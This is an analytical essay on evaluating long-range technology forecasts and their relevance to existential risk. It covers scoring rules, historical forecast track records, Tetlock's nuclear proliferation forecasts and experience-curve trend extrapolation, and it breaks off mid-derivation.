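# Can technology forecasting be improved, and do better forecasts reduce existential risk?

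## The two claims and how forecasting skill is measured

Long-range technology forecasting means estimating, ten or more years ahead, what machines, drugs, weapons and software people will have, how well these will work and what they will cost. Governments and companies have paid for such forecasts since at least the 1960s. More recently, some researchers and funders have become interested in them because of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Engineered pathogens and advanced AI are two commonly named sources of that risk. Both technologies are still developing, so anyone preparing for them has to guess what is coming.

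The case for investing in improving technology forecasting rests on two claims. The first is that people, and now AI systems, can learn to predict long-range technological change better than they do today by using better methods of research and discussion. The second is that the knowledge gained this way helps someone reduce existential risk. The two claims are easy to confuse. When the Forecasting Research Institute announced its launch, it reasoned that all decisions rely on prediction, so more accurate prediction should lead to better decisions. In the same announcement, it conceded that forecasting had "yet to realize its potential" as an aid to decisions.

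Weather scientists have long distinguished a forecast's quality from its value. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, defined quality as how well a forecast matches what happened, and value as how much it helps someone make a decision. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a panel of meteorologists, gives the example of predicting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which will be right but won't change what anyone does. A forecast can also be useful without long-range skill. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, bet that forecasters who are accurate only a few years ahead can still guide policy, provided officials keep adjusting as new data arrive.

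The last of those three, the psychologist Philip Tetlock of the University of Pennsylvania, has done more than anyone to make forecasting something researchers can test. The term "superforecaster" came out of his tournaments and means a person selected for top accuracy in earlier tournaments, mostly on questions that settled within about a year. He is now chief scientist of the Forecasting Research Institute. Much of the money has come from the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* lists one grant of $10.08 million to the institute. Coefficient Giving closed its dedicated Forecasting Fund on March 30, 2026, though it still makes some forecasting grants through other funds.

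### From a better forecast to a lower risk

A forecaster might predict in 2026 that by 2036 a benchtop machine able to assemble a whole virus genome will cost less than a family car. For this forecast to make anyone safer, it has to be more accurate than what people would have assumed without it. It also has to bear on a choice, which it wouldn't if a government would license the machines whatever they cost. It has to reach someone who can act on it, such as the official who drafts the licensing rule. The official has to believe it and act differently as a result, which may not happen if there is no budget or no minister willing to sponsor the bill. Finally, the rule has to work, which it might not if a foreign manufacturer ignored it.

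If each of the six conditions had a 70% probability of holding, given the ones before it, all six would hold about 12% of the time, because the probabilities multiply. Better forecasting methods mostly improve accuracy, and even a large improvement helps little if, say, no official reads the forecast.

Karger and colleagues describe the gap as one between prediction and preemption, and they try to express part of it as a formula. They set the policy usefulness of a forecast equal to its accuracy times its "rapidity of delivery", each on a scale from 0 to 1. A perfect forecast that arrives too late has zero usefulness, as does a prompt forecast with no accuracy. A longer forecast horizon, the time between making a forecast and learning the outcome, increases rapidity by giving society more warning but reduces accuracy. Usefulness peaks at horizons of 5 to 10 years if accuracy decays quickly,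 and at 20 to 40 years if it decays slowly. They assumed these decay rates to illustrate the tradeoff.

The same paper sketches what success might look like. In its hypothetical example, engineered pathogens have a 10% chance of wiping out humanity by 2100, and ordinary expert advice would lead to a policy that cuts this to 8%. With better forecasts, questions, explanations and policy estimates, the figure might fall to 5.7% instead. The authors call these effect sizes guesswork. Their "ultimate elusive metric" is how much tournament data would really improve an official's odds of picking the right policy.

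### Questions, scores and baselines

Testing forecasting skill requires forecasts that could turn out wrong. A proper forecasting question includes an event, a deadline, and a rule for deciding afterward whether the event happened. Applying that rule is called resolution. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) collected old predictions that meet this standard and many that don't. A 1980 forecast that the world's population would be 6.35 billion in 2000 can be checked against the actual figure. A 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 fails the standard because it didn't specify how accurate a reliable forecast would be.

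The forecaster also has to state a probability. Someone whose predictions come true half the time has done well if they gave each one a 50% chance and badly if they gave each one 90%. A sensible starting point is the base rate, which is how often events of the same kind have happened. For a new technology, it is often unclear which events are of the same kind, and there are no past cases of human extinction to count.

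The usual way to grade probability forecasts is the Brier score, named after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. The score on one question is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, while a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way. But *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so its scale runs from 0 to 2 and a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.5. Karger and colleagues also use that scale.

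Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not game. Suppose the event's true chance is *q*. A forecaster who says *p* can expect a score of

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The forecaster has no control over *q*(1 − *q*), and the other term is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so forecasters do best by stating their honest belief. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. Kolassa points out in *The Brier score and its decomposition* that absolute error is not proper. Under that rule, someone who believes an event is 70% likely would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% but only 0.30 for saying 100%.

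We can't judge a forecaster's score without knowing how hard the questions were. Muehlhauser's example of an easy question is whether the world will have more than 5 billion people in ten years. Researchers therefore compare forecasters with a baseline, a rule that takes no insight to apply, such as "no change", "the trend continues" or the base rate. Brier worked through ten rain forecasts for occasions on which it rained three times. Saying "30%" every time would have scored 0.21 on the 0-to-1 scale. The actual forecasts scored 0.095, which is evidence of skill because it is about 55% lower than the baseline.

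A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, and so on. In Kolassa's made-up data, 9 of the 12 events given a 75% chance happened, which matches the forecast exactly, but 2 of the 8 events given a 0% chance also happened. Good calibration alone is weak evidence of skill, because someone who gives the base rate on every question can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that judging by calibration can penalize useful forecasts. The Brier score reflects both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

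### Combining forecasts and making them conditional

Most forecasting projects ask many people and then combine their answers, a step called aggregation. When forecasts are scored by squared error, the average forecast never scores worse than the forecasters do on average, though it can score worse than the best of them. For example, if two people give probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 to an event that happens, their scores are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085, while their averaged forecast of 0.75 scores 0.0625.

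When probabilities are small, the method of combining individual forecasts matters a lot. If five people put the probability of a disaster at 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 40%, their median forecast is 3% and their mean is 10.2%. A reader who sees only "the group's forecast" would not know that one person accounts for most of the difference.

A conditional forecast is a probability for one event given that another happens. Here it mainly serves to connect a distant outcome to something observable soon. In a 2022 example from Karger and colleagues, global economic growth above 15% a year by 2045 has a 45% chance if AI scores above 70% on a set of programming problems by 2030, and a 10% chance if it does not. A forecaster who learned the programming result would therefore learn a lot about growth. In their contrasting example, the chance of rapid growth is 15% whether or not the Red Sox win the World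 Series.

Conditional forecasts can mislead policymakers. A forecaster might expect worse flooding if governments adopt a steep carbon tax than if they do not, because governments would adopt the tax only once the floods were bad. The tax would look harmful or useless even if it worked. Karger and colleagues propose asking instead what would happen if the policy took effect immediately, with everything else unchanged. That is closer to what an official needs to know, but nobody can resolve the question because the policy does not take effect immediately.

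### Why rare disasters are hard to score

Existential risks are hopefully improbable, and forecasts of improbable events are hard to score. Suppose the disaster in each question has a true probability of 1%. One forecaster always says 1%, and another always says 0.1%. The second forecaster's estimate is too low by a factor of ten, an error that could easily lead a government to spend its money elsewhere. Their Brier scores are as follows.

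| Outcome | Says 1% | Says 0.1% | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disaster (99% of questions) | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 0.1%, by 0.000099 |
| Disaster (1% of questions) | 0.9801 | 0.998001 | 1%, by 0.017901 |
| Average | 0.0099 | 0.009981 | 1%, by 0.000081 |

The better forecaster scores better by 0.000081 per question on average, but worse on 99 questions out of 100. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, give formulas for how much such a gap varies by chance. Here its standard deviation on a single question is 0.018 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 0.0018, which is some 22 times the average gap. The noise in the average shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions, so it takes about 2,000 independent questions for the expected gap to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously.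 Even then, the observed gap would fall below that threshold about half the time.

With 100 questions, there is a 37% chance that no disaster occurs, in which case the forecaster who was wrong by a factor of ten gets the better score. If both probabilities are ten times smaller, with a true chance of 0.1% and a forecast of 0.01%, the number of questions needed rises to about 20,000.

The logarithmic score helps somewhat. It is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so it responds to ratios between probabilities, while the Brier score responds to differences. In the 1% example, it lowers the requirement to roughly 1,100 questions. It also penalizes false certainty more heavily. If the true chance is 1%, the Brier score ranks a forecast of zero above any forecast over 2%, which follows from the formulas in Serafini and colleagues. *The problem with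 the Brier score* argues that the score should not be trusted at all because of this ranking. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who says zero and is wrong scores minus infinity, which later forecasts cannot offset. Karger and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score for existential-risk tournaments for that reason.

Neither rule makes up for the missing questions. The calculation also assumes that cases are independent, but the disasters people worry about in any one decade share causes, such as a war between great powers. If humans went extinct, nobody would be left to score the forecasts about extinction.

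### Why long-range skill is slow to test

Forecasts of technological change short of catastrophe are easier to score, because many of the events will happen and some will not. According to Paleka and colleagues, the best test is to ask about events whose outcomes are still unknown, wait for them to resolve, and score the answers. But Muehlhauser notes that every such study of forecasts of ten years or more takes at least a decade. A researcher who tries a method, waits for the result and tries an improved version might complete three or four rounds in a career, while weather forecasters can do that in a week.

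Researchers use three shortcuts to measure long-range forecasting skill. They can score predictions that people made decades ago, but many of those were vague, and few came with probabilities or a baseline to compare them with. They can run a backtest, which applies a forecasting method to past data using only what was known at the time. This works well for formulas but badly for people, who already know what happened next. Or they can test people on short-range questions and hope the skill carries over to long-range ones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cautions that a forecaster may be well calibrated on whether an AI system will pass a given test score next year but poorly calibrated on when AI will match human intelligence in general.

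Karger and colleagues favor another workaround, called reciprocal scoring. They would split skilled forecasters into separate teams and ask each to predict the other's median answer to a question that will not resolve for decades. Each team learns within days how close it came. The teams have an incentive to think hard only if each believes the other is trying to get the right answer, and the organizers have to prevent collusion and lazy guessing. Even then, the researchers acknowledge, the teams may converge because they share a misconception, which would take 25 years to discover in a 25-year forecast.

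## Long-range forecasts scored decades later

Several teams have checked how many technology forecasts from the 1960s to the 1990s came true. For forecasts looking more than ten years ahead, the success rates they found range from 14% to 76%. Much of that gap seems to come from differences in what each team counted as a success, so the rates mean little unless we know each team's scoring rules.

### Kahn and Wiener's list for the year 2000

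In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, one of the best-known works of professional futurism. Kahn had become known as a nuclear strategist at RAND before co-founding a think tank, the Hudson Institute. The book drew on five years of the institute's work and lists 100 technical innovations that Kahn and Wiener considered very likely by the end of the century.

Richard Albright published scores for that list in 2002. Muehlhauser describes the method in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016). Eight judges with scientific and industrial backgrounds rated each item from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made them wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. About 45 of the 100 items passed, which required an average rating of 2 or lower.

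The judges gave their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers. They gave their worst ratings to human hibernation, excavation with nuclear explosives, and inexpensive missile defense. Kott and Perconti (2018) report in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* that about 80% of Albright's items in computing and communication passed, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. Albright's explanation was that computers and communication equipment had already been getting steadily better and cheaper by 1967, so forecasters only had to expect the trend to continue.

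It is hard to say whether 45% is a good score. Muehlhauser points out that nobody polled other experts in 1967 about the same 100 items, so there is no baseline. Many items were also ambiguous. The judges agreed most on plainly worded ones, such as satellite broadcasts, and least on ones like "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

Muehlhauser is more confident that Kahn and Wiener were too sure of themselves. They wrote that one could find a responsible opinion giving each innovation a "great likelihood", and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of these estimates. This could mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the items to come true, or only that they thought most items had a good chance. Muehlhauser prefers the first reading because the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations, to which they gave even odds, give or take a factor of five, or probabilities between 17%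 and 83%. If they thought everything on the main list was likelier than everything on the second, they must have given each of the 100 items a probability above 83%.

The Brier score penalizes that much confidence heavily. Someone who gave all 100 items a 90% chance and got 45 right would score 0.45, while someone who knew nothing and said 50% every time would score 0.25. Kahn and Wiener might have objected to being graded, since they also wrote that the book did not try to predict "any particular aspect of the future". Muehlhauser takes this disclaimer to cover the book's broad scenarios but not its list of inventions.

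### Why one study finds 14% and another 76%

A large 2013 study of technology forecasts by Fye and colleagues gives the most discouraging figure. According to Kott and Perconti, each forecast named the year in which something would happen, and it counted as a success if the event came within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side. A forecast made in 1980 about the year 2000 would succeed if the event happened between 1994 and 2006. About 38 to 39% of forecasts succeeded at horizons of up to ten years, but only 14% did at horizons of 11 to 20 years. Fye's team excluded longer horizons as outliers.

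The drop is striking because the rule allows larger errors in long-range forecasts. A five-year forecast can miss by up to a year and a half, and a 20-year forecast by up to six years.

Muehlhauser liked the openness of this study's method enough to commission a follow-up from the same researchers, on long-range forecasts only. The follow-up was flawed because the researchers treated every prediction as a claim that something would first happen around a given year, even when the forecaster had meant something else. Open Philanthropy advises against drawing major conclusions from the results, though it thinks the collected forecasts might be useful to someone with a better way of judging them.

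Kott and Perconti, both of the US Army Research Laboratory, applied a more lenient test to predictions from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. They drew the predictions from a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by Michael O'Hanlon, papers from an Army planning project and a war novel by an Army intelligence officer. After they discarded anything too vague to judge, 81 statements remained. Ten senior Army scientists then judged whether each technology existed, giving partial credit for near misses. A technology counted if anyone in any country had built a complete system and proved it in tests, put one on sale, or fielded one, even experimentally. The average score was 0.76.

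Suppose someone predicted in 1996 that armies would have a certain sensor by 2020, and the sensor was ready in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count that forecast as correct. Under Fye's rule it would be wrong, because the sensor had to be ready between about 2013 and 2027. The two studies also cover different forecasts, but the difference in scoring alone could explain much of the gap between 14% and 76%.

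Some of the 81 statements were also easy to get right, such as the prediction that computers would be widely used on the battlefield. Others contradicted each other. One source expected an electromagnetic gun on an aerial gunship and another expected no such guns on ground or air platforms, so one of them was going to be right. The researchers also removed the original caveats, turning "X may be possible if the research goes well" into "X will be available". Some of the forecasts came from the Army's own planners, who may have been describing what the Army already intended to fund.

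Kott and Perconti counted predicted technologies that never arrived, but not technologies that arrived without anyone predicting them, which they consider a far more serious limitation. A defense ministry that scores 0.76 on its list could still be surprised by a technology that was never on it. The study also left out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which makes it less informative about existential risk.

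The study does support Albright on one point. Forecasts about sensing, networks, cyberattack and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armor and vehicles averaged 0.65. If the two groups were equally predictable, a gap that large would occur by chance between 0.4% and 3.5% of the time, depending on how one treats half-right forecasts. Forecasts of weapons fired at visible targets scored lowest, at 0.50.

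Kott and Perconti compare their result with a much smaller set of forecasts from mental health care. In 1981, forecasters predicted whether each of 18 developments would happen within 30 years. They got 13 right, or 72%, which is close to Kott and Perconti's 76%. With so few forecasts, however, someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 5% of the time.

### Three science-fiction writers

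Holden Karnofsky, then co-CEO of Open Philanthropy, had argued that AI could make this the most important century in human history. A common reply was that people are hopeless at foreseeing such things, so he worked with a small firm, Arb Research, to score the nonfiction predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He wanted to test people who weren't remembered for their accuracy, and he chose these three because people sometimes call them the "Big Three" of science fiction (Karnofsky 2022, *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*).

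Arb searched 475 files, about a third of the three men's nonfiction, and marked each prediction right, wrong or ambiguous. It also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend behind it). The table covers predictions at least 30 years out, leaves out the ambiguous ones, and counts predictions rated 4 or 5 as difficult.

| Writer | All predictions | Technological capabilities only | Difficult predictions |
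|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 right (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |

Karnofsky is most impressed by Asimov, who predicted in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use their phone screens to study documents and read books. But Asimov also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky finds Clarke's correct predictions less bold and Heinlein's record really bad. He calls the three, as a group, mediocre but not clueless.

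These percentages are less reliable than they look. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb usually filled in the author's average time horizon. If ambiguous predictions count as failures, Asimov's score drops from 44% to 35%. The scorers also judged each prediction's difficulty decades later, when it is hard to recall what seemed obvious in 1964. Karnofsky disagreed when Arb lowered the difficulty of a Clarke prediction about communications satellites.

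Other people disagreed about which predictions were right. A reader of Karnofsky's post complained that Heinlein got no credit for writing in 1949 that space travel would arrive in much less than fifty years, which it did. Spicer, in *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report*, had a language model repeat Arb's work on one Asimov article, in which Arb had found 14 predictions. The model found 10 of them and gave 7 of those the same score as Arb. Dan Luu reviewed a different group of futurists and found their record "quite bad" overall, according to Linch's (2022) summary.

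Karnofsky also cites a comparison of predictions that the inventor Ray Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2009 and 2019. About as many of the 2009 predictions turned out true or weakly true as false or weakly false, but for 2019 the false ones outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one. The 2019 predictions may also have been bolder, so we can't attribute the whole decline in accuracy to the extra ten years.

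### How much these records can teach

Muehlhauser looked for this kind of evidence in a 2019 review and concluded that it is difficult to learn much of value from it. He cited vague wording, unstated probabilities and missing baselines. He also noted that even precise forecasts can be hard to check and that forecasters had little incentive to be accurate. Researchers usually cannot tell which methods made a forecaster accurate, and it is unclear how far the results apply to the forecasts people need now.

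Careful work can deal with some of these problems. Kott and Perconti dropped vague statements and had several judges score each of the rest. But even a precise forecast can be hard to check. A 1967 forecast said the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over in 2000. The researchers on Muehlhauser's follow-up project found two sources for the true number that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over.

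Researchers cannot recover probabilities that nobody wrote down, and they can no longer ask the experts of 1967 what they would have guessed. Arb's difficulty ratings are the best substitute in these studies, but they depend on hindsight.

Karnofsky accepts that many past forecasters were overconfident but thinks that is a separate question from whether they could make interesting, true predictions. He notes that people who try often get 40 to 50% of their interesting predictions right. He also argues that the science-fiction writers mostly guessed without preparation, so modern forecasters who collect evidence, weigh counterarguments and practice calibration should do better.

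That last step assumes that effort improves long-range forecasts, and these records give that assumption little support. Kahn and Wiener drew on five years of institutional research and got about 45% right, while Asimov got 44% and Clarke 47%. The lists differ in difficulty and the judges used different rules, so the similar scores don't show that effort is useless, but there would need to be better evidence to justify expecting a large benefit from it.

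### Probabilities given in 1988 and 1997

The evidence is better for politics than for technology. Tetlock began collecting probability forecasts from experts in the 1980s and published the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Most of the questions resolved within five years. Specialists had trouble beating well-educated outsiders, and on matters such as leader turnover they had trouble beating base rates. Tetlock and Dan Gardner later wrote, in a passage that Open Philanthropy quotes, that accuracy had "declined toward chance five years out". Muehlhauser checked the figures in the 2005 book and found a smaller decline than that phrase had led him to expect.

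The project also included a few questions with a 25-year deadline, which could not all be scored until 2022. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. In 1988, 13 people estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power, with at least one test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people answered the same question about a slightly different set of 21, along with 40 questions about whether national borders would change through secession, war or negotiation.

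The researchers picked these topics to give forecasters what they call a sporting chance. Borders and nuclear status change slowly and for partly known reasons, unlike, say, who will be president in 25 years. They also left out countries like Iceland, whose nuclear status anyone could have predicted. Forecasters counted as specialists if the topic was a large part of their professional work. There were four proliferation specialists in 1988 and eleven in 1997, plus nine border specialists in 1997.

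The table gives average Brier scores on the 0-to-1 scale, where lower is better. The "base rate" column gives the scores of an imaginary forecaster who knew how often changes would happen but not where. No one in 1988 or 1997 could have known that, so it is a demanding baseline.

| Question and horizon | Share that changed | Always "no change" | Base rate | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
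| Nuclear status, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

At 25 years, proliferation specialists had half the error of the base-rate forecaster. On average, they had given a 72% chance to the cases of proliferation that happened and 9% to those that didn't, while generalists had given 52% and 13%. Specialists also raised fewer false alarms, which is evidence against the suspicion that they exaggerate the danger to make their field look important. When they gave proliferation more than a 50% chance, it failed to happen 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists.

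Border specialists had no such advantage. In their 25-year forecasts, they gave the changes that occurred an average probability of 37%, slightly less than the generalists' 41%.

Accuracy fell with time on both topics. Tetlock and colleagues estimate that Brier scores worsened by about 0.002 a year for proliferation and 0.005 a year for borders. This is partly because more things change in 25 years than in five, which also raises the base-rate forecaster's error. People predicting borders had about a third less error than the base-rate forecaster at five years but only about an eighth less at 25, while proliferation specialists kept much more of their lead.

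This is evidence against the view that nobody can foresee anything in world politics 25 years ahead, but it is thin. The positive cases in the proliferation data come from only three countries, India and Pakistan, which tested in 1998, and North Korea, which tested in 2006. The gap between specialists and generalists is statistically significant by the usual test, but that test treats a country's 5-, 10- and 25-year scores as separate observations. Someone who was right about Pakistan within 5 years was bound to score well at 10 and 25 years too.

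Tetlock and colleagues also acknowledge small samples, a crude measure of expertise, a poor probability scale and a schedule so rushed that people spent about a minute on each country. Forecasters could answer only in steps of 10%, and 65% of all answers were zero. Someone who thought a country had a 2% chance of testing a bomb had to round it down to "impossible". They also concede that they asked easy questions about a calm period of history, and say they are surprised to have found anything worth writing up.

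They also extend their curves to 50 and 100 years, and estimate that proliferation specialists would still beat someone who always says 50%. Always saying 50% is very easy to beat when events are rare. On the 25-year border questions, someone who always said "no change" would have beaten it.

### How small risks add up

A question like "Will this happen within 25 years?" asks for a cumulative probability, the chance of at least one occurrence before the deadline. Let *f* be the chance in a single period, and assume it is the same in every period regardless of what came before. The chance of getting through *T* periods without the event is (1 − *f*)ᵀ, so the chance of at least one event is

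*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵀ.

If nuclear war has a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance of avoiding it for a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 36.6%. The chance of at least one nuclear war is therefore 63.4%.

People tend to make one of two mistakes when converting a yearly risk to a longer period. Some add up the yearly risks, so 1% per year becomes 100% over a century and an impossible 150% over 150 years. Addition is nearly accurate over short periods, since five years at 1% comes to 5% by addition and 4.9% by the formula. Others stay close to the yearly figure, as if a 1% risk per year were still about 1% per century. For existential risk, this second mistake is more dangerous because it makes a serious long-term threat look negligible.

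Tetlock and colleagues checked their forecasters against the formula. If the risk is constant, someone who gives a 20% chance for five years should give 36% for ten and 67% for 25. The forecasters did give higher estimates for longer periods, and on average their answers were closer to the formula than to simple addition. But most of those who started at 10% or more did not raise their estimates enough. Proliferation specialists came closest to the formula. Forecasters might have had good reason to depart from it if the risk was likely to fall after the first few years, but Tetlock and colleagues doubt that this explains the pattern between 1997 and 2022.

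Logical consistency does not guarantee accuracy. A person who starts too high and then adjusts too little can make a good 25-year forecast by luck.

The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The last column for each group shows what its ten-year figure would imply if the risk stayed constant.

| Horizon | Specialists | Implied by their 10-year figure | Generalists | Implied by their 10-year figure |
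|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | – | 13% | – |
| 25 years | 11% | 12% | 18% | 29% |
| 50 years | 29% | 23% | 30% | 50% |
| 100 years | 40% | 40% | 42% | 75% |

The specialists' averages are close to what the formula gives, while the generalists' are far below it. This is only a rough check, because averages don't show how each person reasoned, and the formula overstates what the average should be when people start from very different figures.

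Specialists scored better on these questions because there was no nuclear war. If one had broken out between 1997 and 2007, they would have scored worse, with a Brier score of 0.85 against the generalists' 0.73, according to the paper. Their good score is very weak evidence that 11% was a sensible estimate, since 25 years without nuclear war would be unsurprising whether the true figure was 11% or 1%.

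### What made the accurate forecasters accurate

In 1997, one forecaster explained that many states could build a nuclear bomb but that powerful forces deterred them, and that the real worries were South Asia and North Korea. The forecaster expected India and Pakistan to declare themselves nuclear powers soon and North Korea to take five to ten years. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. The pattern of answers from proliferation specialists suggests that most of them thought along similar lines.

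Tetlock and colleagues suspect that a few questions would reproduce most of this: whether the country has an active weapons program, whether it believes its survival is at stake, and whether alliances could reassure it or sanctions, strikes or economic help could persuade it to stop. They suggest that specialists did worse on borders because political scientists' knowledge of secession is less solid than nuclear engineers' knowledge of bombs. That is plausible, but with only two topics to compare, it is a guess.

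The study also doesn't show that studying proliferation makes people better at forecasting it. People weren't randomly assigned to become specialists, so the specialists may have differed from the generalists in care, numeracy or interest in the subject. All of them answered under the same conditions, without training or discussion. This problem is worse for the technology hit counts, because Kahn and Wiener, Asimov and the Army's planners differed in method, subject, period and ambition, and we can't tell which difference mattered.

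Averaging is a partial exception, because researchers can apply it to forecasts people have already made. Tetlock and colleagues drew 500 random groups of each size and scored their combined forecasts. Larger groups usually did better, with diminishing returns, and the benefit was greatest at 25 years. A more complicated formula, meant to account for people having different information, was more accurate than the plain average at five and ten years but slightly less accurate at 25. These data therefore give some support to averaging at long range, at least on two topics in world politics.

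A skeptic can still call the proliferation result a fluke. One proposal is to have skeptics and optimists commit to numbers before the next study. A skeptic might expect expertise to give no advantage beyond five years, with a standard deviation of 0.1 on a standard scale of effect size, and an optimist might expect an advantage of 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The observed advantage was 0.4, which would be four standard deviations from the skeptic's guess but less than one and a half from the optimist's. The two sides would also have to agree on the questions beforehand, since the choice of topics could produce either answer.

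Even a convincing repeat would not settle whether people can forecast technology decades ahead. India, Pakistan and North Korea were acquiring a kind of weapon that the United States had built in 1945, and the uncertainty was mostly about what their governments would do. Forecasting an invention means judging whether it will work at all. Forecasts about information technology came true more often than others in both Albright's study and Kott and Perconti's, which is the most useful clue in the technology records. Albright attributed this to steady trends, and researchers can test that explanation on historical data without waiting decades for new forecasts to resolve.

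## Trend extrapolation tested on past data

If Albright was right about steady trends, a forecaster might do well just by measuring a technology's rate of improvement and assuming it will continue. Several teams have tested this idea on past data for dozens of technologies.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, a former chief executive of Intel, famously predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers now use "Moore's law" for the broader claim that a technology's cost changes by a fixed percentage each year:

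cost after *t* years = cost today × e^(−*gt*).

Here *g* is the yearly fall in the logarithm of cost. A value of 0.1, or a 10% log decline, means cost drops by about 9.5% a year.

Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft manufacturing, proposed in 1936 that cost depends on how much manufacturers have made, whatever the date. Wright's law is

cost = *a* × output^(−*b*),

where output is the total number of units ever made, *a* is the cost of the first unit, and *b* sets how fast costs fall. Each doubling of cumulative output multiplies the cost by 2^(−*b*). For solar panels, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated *b* at 0.38, so each doubling cut the price by about 23%.

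Moore's law and Wright's law give the same forecast whenever cumulative output grows exponentially, as the economist Devendra Sahal showed in 1979. For solar panels, the logarithm of cumulative output rose by about 0.318 a year. Multiplying that by the Wright's law exponent, 0.38, gives a yearly decline of 0.121 in the logarithm of price. Lafond and colleagues found the same rate by fitting Moore's law directly.

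Wright's law and Moore's law make different predictions when the pace of production changes. If governments suddenly built solar farms much faster, Wright's law implies that prices would fall faster too, while Moore's law implies that they would keep falling at the same rate. An official deciding on a subsidy therefore needs to know which law is right. The correlation between production and price doesn't establish that learning by doing, a common explanation for Wright's law, makes prices fall. Lower prices also lead people to buy more, so some of the causation may run the other way.

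### Testing the laws on dozens of technologies

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six forecasting formulas on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy and beer. Each technology had between 10 and 39 years of unbroken data on cost and production. The researchers chose a past year, fitted each formula to the data up to that year, forecast every later year on record, and repeated this from other starting years.

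Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the main comparison, as often happens when a formula has too many adjustable parameters. Differences in error between technologies were about ten times as large as differences between the remaining five formulas.

Errors grew steadily with the forecast horizon. On average, the square root of the error in log cost rose by about 0.025 for each additional year ahead. For example, Nagy and colleagues used data up to 2009 to forecast that home solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error of a factor of two, and 2 cents in 2030, with a typical error of a factor of about five.

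Lafond and colleagues later ran a similar test on 51 technologies. Their Wright's law forecasts used actual future production, which real forecasters don't know. Even so, Wright's law only slightly outperformed Moore's law, because cumulative output usually grows so smoothly that it adds little information beyond the date. Someone who also had to forecast production might lose that small advantage altogether.

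### How wide the error band should be

A trend line is much more useful if the forecaster knows how far off it is likely to be. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) derives a formula for the likely error by treating the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock with standard deviation *s*. The shocks are permanent, so each year's change starts from the previous year's actual cost.

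There are two sources of error in a forecast *t* years ahead. One is future shocks. If they are independent, their variances add up, giving *s*²*t*. The other is that the forecaster doesn't know the true drift and has to estimate it by averaging *m* past yearly changes. That average has a variance of *s*²/*m*. The forecaster then multiplies the estimated drift by *t*, which multiplies its variance by *t*², giving *s*²*t*²/*m*. Past and future shocks are independent, so the total is

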